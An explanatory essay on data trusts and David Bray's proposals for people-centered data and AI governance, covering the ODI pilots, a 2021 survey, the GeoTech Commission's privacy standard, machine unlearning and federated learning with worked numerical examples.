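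The wildlife pilot explored a trust for photographs and shipping invoices, which developers could use to train software that helps border officers recognize illegal animals and animal products. In the food-waste pilot, the ODI worked with WRAP, a British non-profit, to see whether a trust could help businesses measure waste in their supply chains.

The ODI reported "huge demand" from organizations around the world to explore data trusts. But according to its report on the pilots, quoted by Tech Monitor, "not enough data holders could spare time" in the food-waste pilot. Expressing interest takes little effort, so an organization's willingness to give up staff time is probably a better measure of demand.

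In *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, Bunting and Lansdell (2019) studied how the three pilots might make decisions. They found it unclear whether a food-waste trust's benefits would outweigh its costs and risks. In every pilot, the partners still had to settle the trust's purpose and values, and to some extent they risked developing the technology before defining the need for it. Many of the data providers wanted to control exactly how others would use their data. Bunting and Lansdell point out that nobody can predict every use, so a trust needs some discretion. With too little, it becomes a slow way of asking each provider for permission. But providers who value control have good reason not to grant it more.

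According to Tech Monitor, a legal report that accompanied the pilots identified four obstacles. An organization needs a new legal justification to share people's data through a trust if they did not agree to this when it collected the data. The trust must also protect commercial secrets, get licences for any intellectual property, and ensure that sharing the data doesn't break the providers' contracts with others. In the transit example, riders handed over their data to pay for bus trips, and the company that runs the fare-card system might have its own claims to the data.

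Setting up a data trust takes time. According to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*, the ODI found it hard to estimate how much work a data trust would take to build and run. The British teams hadn't settled their trusts' purposes after about three months. Bray was proposing to build one during a pandemic, when information would lose much of its value if it arrived a few months late.

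The pilots also left open who would pay for a data trust in the long run. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says early studies focused on not-for-profit models. It argues that a trust could distribute profits to shareholders and stay independent with the right governance. This would be hard to reconcile with the undivided loyalty that Delacroix and Lawrence want, because their trustees can take a fee but can't profit from the trust.

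### The 2021 survey

GPAI's 2021 survey shows that practice was still far from the theory two years later. Of the 45 respondents, 22 were practitioners and 23 were experts. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents worked in Europe.

The researchers asked the 22 practitioners which of six functions of a data trust their projects performed. These included pooling data, negotiating its use, appointing expert trustees and binding those trustees with fiduciary duties. The average was between four and five, and seven practitioners said their projects performed all six. Of those seven projects, one had given no name, two weren't yet active, and two developed technology for data trusts, including Sightline Innovation, whose chief executive had spoken on Bray's panel. Another preferred not to call itself a data trust. The last, Worker Info Exchange, helps gig workers get access to data about their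 work, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees with fiduciary duties. When they asked, it agreed that it didn't yet meet the definition. So none of the projects in the survey was a data trust by GPAI's definition.

Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and 80% were less than five years old or not yet operating. Most relied on philanthropy, public funding or private investment, and only a quarter described earning revenue, for example from membership fees or from selling access to data. Having few members weakens a trust's bargaining position and limits its income. At $15 per member a year, the top figure in the loyalty-program example, a trust with 1,000 members would take in $15,000, which wouldn't be enough to pay one full-time trustee.

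Many respondents were optimistic about data trusts, but some experts were losing patience, and a few said the concept had become "somewhat of a fantasy". Others worried that most of the demand came from experts like themselves. They thought attracting enough members would take a dramatic change in culture, understanding and skills. Nesta's more recent warning about the "cold start" problem suggests that recruitment is still difficult.

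## Bray's people-centered rules for organizations and for Congress

Bray has also tried to give people more control over data and AI in ways other than data trusts. He wrote rules for companies that use AI, directed a commission that advised Congress, and later advised Congress himself.

### Advice to companies

Bray and R "Ray" Wang, chief executive of the technology research firm Constellation Research, developed the rules for companies. *Three People-Centered Design Principles for Deep Learning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines people-centered design as principles that benefit all individuals and communities, rather than a few people at others' expense. Deep learning is the kind of AI that trains large neural networks on data. Bray and Wang worried that companies would train these networks badly and then make harmful decisions with them.

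They propose the principles of transparency, explainability and reversibility. Stackpole describes all three in *5 steps to ‘people-centered’ artificial intelligence*, along with the practical steps the pair recommended in a webinar. Suppose the transit agency from the data-trust example uses its crowding model to set its timetable. Transparency means telling everyone involved, in broad terms, how the system works and what data it uses. Explainability means that employees and outsiders can understand how the system reaches its decisions and what managers do with them, so a rider could find out why the agency dropped the 6:10 bus. Reversibility means that the agency can make the model unlearn particular data, such as records from lockdown months that make a route look emptier than it is now.

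Bray and Wang also want companies to have data advocates, people throughout the organization who understand the risks and quality problems in its data, follow a people-centered code of ethics, and catch errors early. A chief data officer isn't enough because, as Bray put it, "it can't be relegated to just a few people." One option is an ombuds function. An ombuds is normally an independent official who hears complaints, but Bray and Wang describe a group drawn from different parts of the business and from "outside constituents".

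Finally, they suggest sorting data into three pools. Trusted data trains the model, queued data might be worth using later, and problematic data is unreliable. The transit agency might trust its own fare records, queue phone-location data from a vendor while staff check it, and class the counts from a faulty door sensor as problematic. Staff would also have to keep reviewing the pools, because trusted data can become outdated, as fare records from 2019 did as a guide to commuting when many riders began working from home.

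Bray still recommended this approach several years later. In May 2023, he shared Stackpole's account of the five steps during an email discussion of a statement on AI by G7 ministers (Bray, 2023).

### Who gets to decide

Bray and Wang define "people-centered" by who benefits, so a company could meet the definition without letting anyone outside it make a decision. The transit agency's riders could learn what data the model uses and why it cut their bus, but none of the three principles lets them keep their records out of the model.

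The ombuds function comes closest to giving outsiders power. But Stackpole doesn't explain who would choose the outside members or whether they could stop a project. If the agency's managers choose these members and can ignore their advice, riders will at most get to voice their concerns.

Reversibility would be more powerful if riders could demand it. But Bray and Wang present it mainly as protection against unwanted bias in the data, and they let the company decide what its model should unlearn.

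The rules still have a practical advantage over data trusts because a company can adopt them immediately, without a new law or institution. A data trust would also need similar rules. A trustee can't check how the agency used riders' records unless the agency is open about it, and can't fully withdraw those records unless the agency can make its models unlearn them. The trust could write both requirements into its contract with the agency, and the trustee would decide when to invoke them.

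### Whether a trained model can forget

Reversibility is the hardest of the three principles to put into practice, because a model trained on a record is still influenced by it after the record is deleted. Bray's July 2020 promise to delete data is hard to keep for the same reason.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the agency predicts tomorrow's passengers on the 6:10 bus by averaging the last four days, which had 10, 12, 14 and 40 passengers. The prediction is 19. If the agency deletes the fourth day's record but doesn't update the model, the prediction is still 19. This is easy to fix with an average, because the agency can subtract 40 from the total and divide by three, which gives 12.

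A neural network can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each record may change many of them slightly. Each record's effect also depends on what the network had already learned, so nobody can simply subtract one rider's contribution. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without her records, but for the largest models this costs far too much to do every time somebody withdraws.

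A method that takes less computing is to split the riders into, say, 20 groups, train a separate model on each group's records, and combine the models' predictions. If one rider leaves, the agency has to retrain only one model, about 5% of the work. But if 200 riders leave at once, they will almost certainly include someone from every group, and the agency will have to retrain all 20 models. Each model also learns from much less data, which can make the predictions worse. The agency has to choose this method before it starts training, which supports Bray and Wang's advice to design for reversibility from the beginning.

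For large language models, much of the research concerns approximate unlearning, in which developers adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it may suppress the information without removing it. A little more training on related text can sometimes bring the material back. Compressing the model can do the same, because storing the weights less precisely may round away the small adjustments that suppressed it.

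Approximate unlearning is better suited to correcting a bias than to withdrawing a rider's records. The agency can test whether a correction has improved the predictions, but a rider who withdraws her records wants to know that nobody can recover them from the model, which is much harder to test.

### The GeoTech Commission's privacy standard

Bray's work with Wang relied on companies to regulate themselves, whereas the GeoTech Commission wanted Congress to act. The commission worked for 14 months and published its recommendations in May 2021. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Bray as its executive director and Vint Cerf as one of 14 commissioners under two co-chairs. Bray described the report as the consensus of leaders from the public and private sectors, so its recommendations belong to the commission rather than to him or Cerf alone.

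The commission received financial support from Accenture Federal Services, whose chief executive was a co-chair, and Amazon Web Services, which had a vice president among the commissioners. Under Atlantic Council policy, donors don't determine a report's conclusions. Still, the commissioners included several technology executives and nobody from a privacy or consumer group.

The commission's main proposal on personal data was a national privacy standard. In its chapter on trust in the digital economy, which the Atlantic Council also published online, the commission recommends that Congress base the standard on these rules:

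- Organizations must explain their privacy policies before they collect data, and get people's "affirmative express consent".
- People can later revoke their consent and have their data destroyed or moved elsewhere.
- Organizations must define what they collect and why, and may not use the data to discriminate against protected groups.
- They must report regularly on what data they collect, keep and destroy.
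- An independent auditor checks them every year, and regulators can carry out their own reviews.
- Federal and state agencies enforce the standard, which overrides state privacy laws that are inconsistent with it.

The standard would also set stricter rules for some kinds of personal data than for others and leave consumer-protection laws on other subjects in place. Much of this resembles a bill by Representative Suzan DelBene, an honorary co-chair of the commission. The chapter describes the bill as combining consent, independent audits and precedence over most state laws.

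The commission had good reason to want regulators involved in the audits. It cites a *New York Times* report that an audit had approved Facebook's privacy policies even after the leak of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The commission also wants Congress to set up or empower an organization to audit trust in the digital economy. The public could raise concerns with this organization, and its ombudsman function would handle appeals without political influence. This is a stronger version of Bray and Wang's ombuds idea because the company under examination wouldn't run it.

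The recommendation that people have a right to have their data destroyed doesn't mention models trained on that data, so a company might delete a woman's medical record and keep using a model built with it. Congress would have to decide whether her right extended to the model, and what the company would have to do if nobody could reliably remove her record's influence from it.

The rule on state laws could also weaken people's protection, depending on what counts as "inconsistent". If a state required stricter consent for genetic data than the national standard did, a company could argue that the state's rule no longer applied. The states that opposed the 23andMe sale relied partly on their own genetic privacy laws. A weak national standard could have prevented them from using those laws, though a strong one might have given customers everywhere similar protection.

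The standard matters for data trusts mainly because it would give Americans rights that a trustee could use. These include the rights to move and erase data, which Delacroix and Lawrence's fitness-app trustee relies on. But the standard has individuals direct where their data goes, and doesn't specify whether they could appoint a trustee to do this for them. Delacroix and Lawrence found the same gap in the GDPR.

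### Data trusts in the commission's report

None of the recommendations in the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) proposes a data trust. Data trusts are mentioned in an appendix on networks for sharing health data, which credits Divya Chander, a physician and GeoTech Center fellow, as its contributor.

The appendix proposes moving data around the internet through Named Data Networking. Computers now usually find data by the address of the machine that stores it. In Named Data Networking, a computer requests data by name, and whoever produced the data signs it cryptographically. Chander's version would also encrypt each piece of data and check the identity of everyone who sends or receives it. She suggests trying this on two projects, one that combines wastewater monitoring with virus testing to spot outbreaks, and another that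 tracks vaccines and reports of side effects.

Chander argues that this would provide a mechanism for data trusts, because people could own encrypted versions of their health data and share only what was necessary. She describes a "public data trust" in which much of the fiduciary responsibility is to name and secure the data as soon as it is created.

This confuses security with loyalty. Encryption can stop a drug company from opening a patient's record without permission, but it can't determine whether giving permission would benefit the patient. That judgment is the trustee's job, so Chander's network could help a data trust but couldn't replace the trustee.

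The appendix also describes the data as immutable, meaning that nobody can alter it. This protects against tampering but is hard to reconcile with the right to have data destroyed. One solution would be to destroy the encryption keys, making the encrypted data unreadable, but any copies already decrypted would remain readable.

### The 2025 testimony

By September 2025, Bray was putting more emphasis on individual choice. In *Testimony of Dr. David Bray*, Bray (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee, "We each deserve a choice as to when an AI uses our data." He appealed to the "right to be left alone", which he credited to Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. He thought people should also choose whether any intellectual property they share with an AI stays on a local machine or goes to the cloud.

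Bray doesn't mention data trusts in his statement to the subcommittee. He attached the GeoTech Commission's report, which includes Chander's appendix, but didn't ask Congress to act on the appendix. In his 2020 essay, he had promised more public participation in data. A right to be left alone mainly lets people decline to participate, and it gives them no say in what happens to data that others choose to share.

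Bray also recommended updating existing laws for particular fields, such as the Privacy Act of 1974 and HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. He considered this more practical than "new, sweeping AI regulations" because different AI methods carry different risks, and the risks of each method depend on its use.

Opposing a broad AI law doesn't necessarily contradict the commission's call for a national privacy standard. A privacy law governs personal data whether or not anyone uses AI to analyze it, and an AI law also governs systems that use no personal data.

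But the laws Bray named would leave large gaps in the choice he wants everyone to have. The Privacy Act mainly covers records held by federal agencies, and HIPAA mainly covers health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. A city transit agency's fare-card records would usually fall outside both. Congress could extend the two laws or update others, but it would have to cover many kinds of data before people had a general right to keep their data out of AI. The commission's standard would be a more direct way to establish that right.

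Open-weight models, which Bray praised, could make a person's choice about their data harder to enforce. Anyone can download and run these models. Bray said they could turn a complicated Veterans Affairs form into a simple conversation. They can also let people use AI on their own computers without sending data to a company. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model trained on someone's records, that person can't make all of them delete or retrain their copies, so the choice would need to come before training began.

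Bray also suggested an AI effort similar to Health Level Seven, a non-profit that develops shared formats for electronic health records, so that different medical AI systems could work with the same data. Shared formats would also help data trusts, since members can't easily move their records between trusts that use incompatible formats.

### How federated learning works

Federated learning, the technology most relevant to Bray's idea of choice, trains one model on data held in several places without collecting it in one place. Bray told the subcommittee that this approach could let individuals and organizations choose whether AI may use their data, "with proper consent", and negotiate a contract in return.

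Suppose two hospitals want to train a model that predicts how long patients will stay. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and sends back the new weights, while the records stay where they are. The coordinator combines the two sets of weights into one model, sends it out again, and repeats the process until the predictions stop improving.

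The usual way to combine the weights is an average that gives more influence to sites with more records. If site $k$ has $n_k$ records and returns the value $w_k$ for a particular weight, the combined value is

$$w = \frac{\sum_k n_k w_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

If one hospital has 100 records and returns 0.2, and the other has 300 records and returns 0.6, the result is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.2 + 300 \times 0.6}{400} = 0.5.$$

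A simple average would be 0.4. The weighted result is closer to the larger hospital's value because that hospital has three-quarters of the records. This weighting is sensible if every record is equally informative, but the model may work less well for the smaller hospital's patients if they differ from the larger hospital's.

Federated learning would also have suited Bray's regional data trust. The transit agency, employers and health department could have trained a shared model without handing all their records to one body. This arrangement would have made it harder to build a surveillance system.

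### What the updates can reveal

Keeping the records in place doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model updates can reveal information in the records. Suppose a hospital trains a model on just one patient, who is 54 and has a blood pressure of 140. The model predicts the length of her stay by multiplying her age and blood pressure by separate weights and adding a constant. If the prediction is two days too high, a standard training step changes the weight for age in proportion to $2 \times 54 = 108$, the weight for blood pressure in proportion to $2 \times 140 = 280$, and the constant in proportion to 2. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third to get 54 and 140, the patient's exact age and blood pressure.

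Real updates usually combine many records and many training steps, so reconstructing a record is much harder, though sometimes still possible. One defense is to encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their combined value. This protects sites less when there are few of them. In the example above, the smaller hospital knows it returned 0.2. If it also knows the combined value and the number of records at each hospital, it can work out that the larger one returned 0.6.

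Another defense is to add random noise to the updates, which hides individual records better but makes the model less accurate. The GeoTech Commission found that both experts and the public struggle with the general trade-off between privacy and usefulness, partly because there are no agreed standards for measuring either.

### Who gives "proper consent"

Federated learning also does not settle who may agree to the training. In the example, the larger hospital might sign a contract with the coordinator without asking any of its 300 patients. The records would never leave the hospital, but a patient who objected to the model's purpose would have no choice about whether their records were used to train it. Bray's phrase "proper consent" rules this out only if it means the patients' consent and not just the hospital's.

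Suppose the hospital does ask, and 30 of the 300 patients refuse. The hospital can respect their choice by leaving out their records, but the coordinator still has 370 of the original 400 records and little reason to offer the 30 better terms. If the 30 had agreed at first and changed their minds after training, the coordinator would also face the problem of unlearning.

A trustee speaking for all 300 patients could refuse to share three-quarters of the coordinator's records, and could therefore demand a share of the benefits or limits on how the coordinator uses the model. Bray's testimony allows for this, since he wants organizations as well as individuals to be able to negotiate. But the negotiating organization could just as easily be the hospital, which may want the model or the money more than its patients do.
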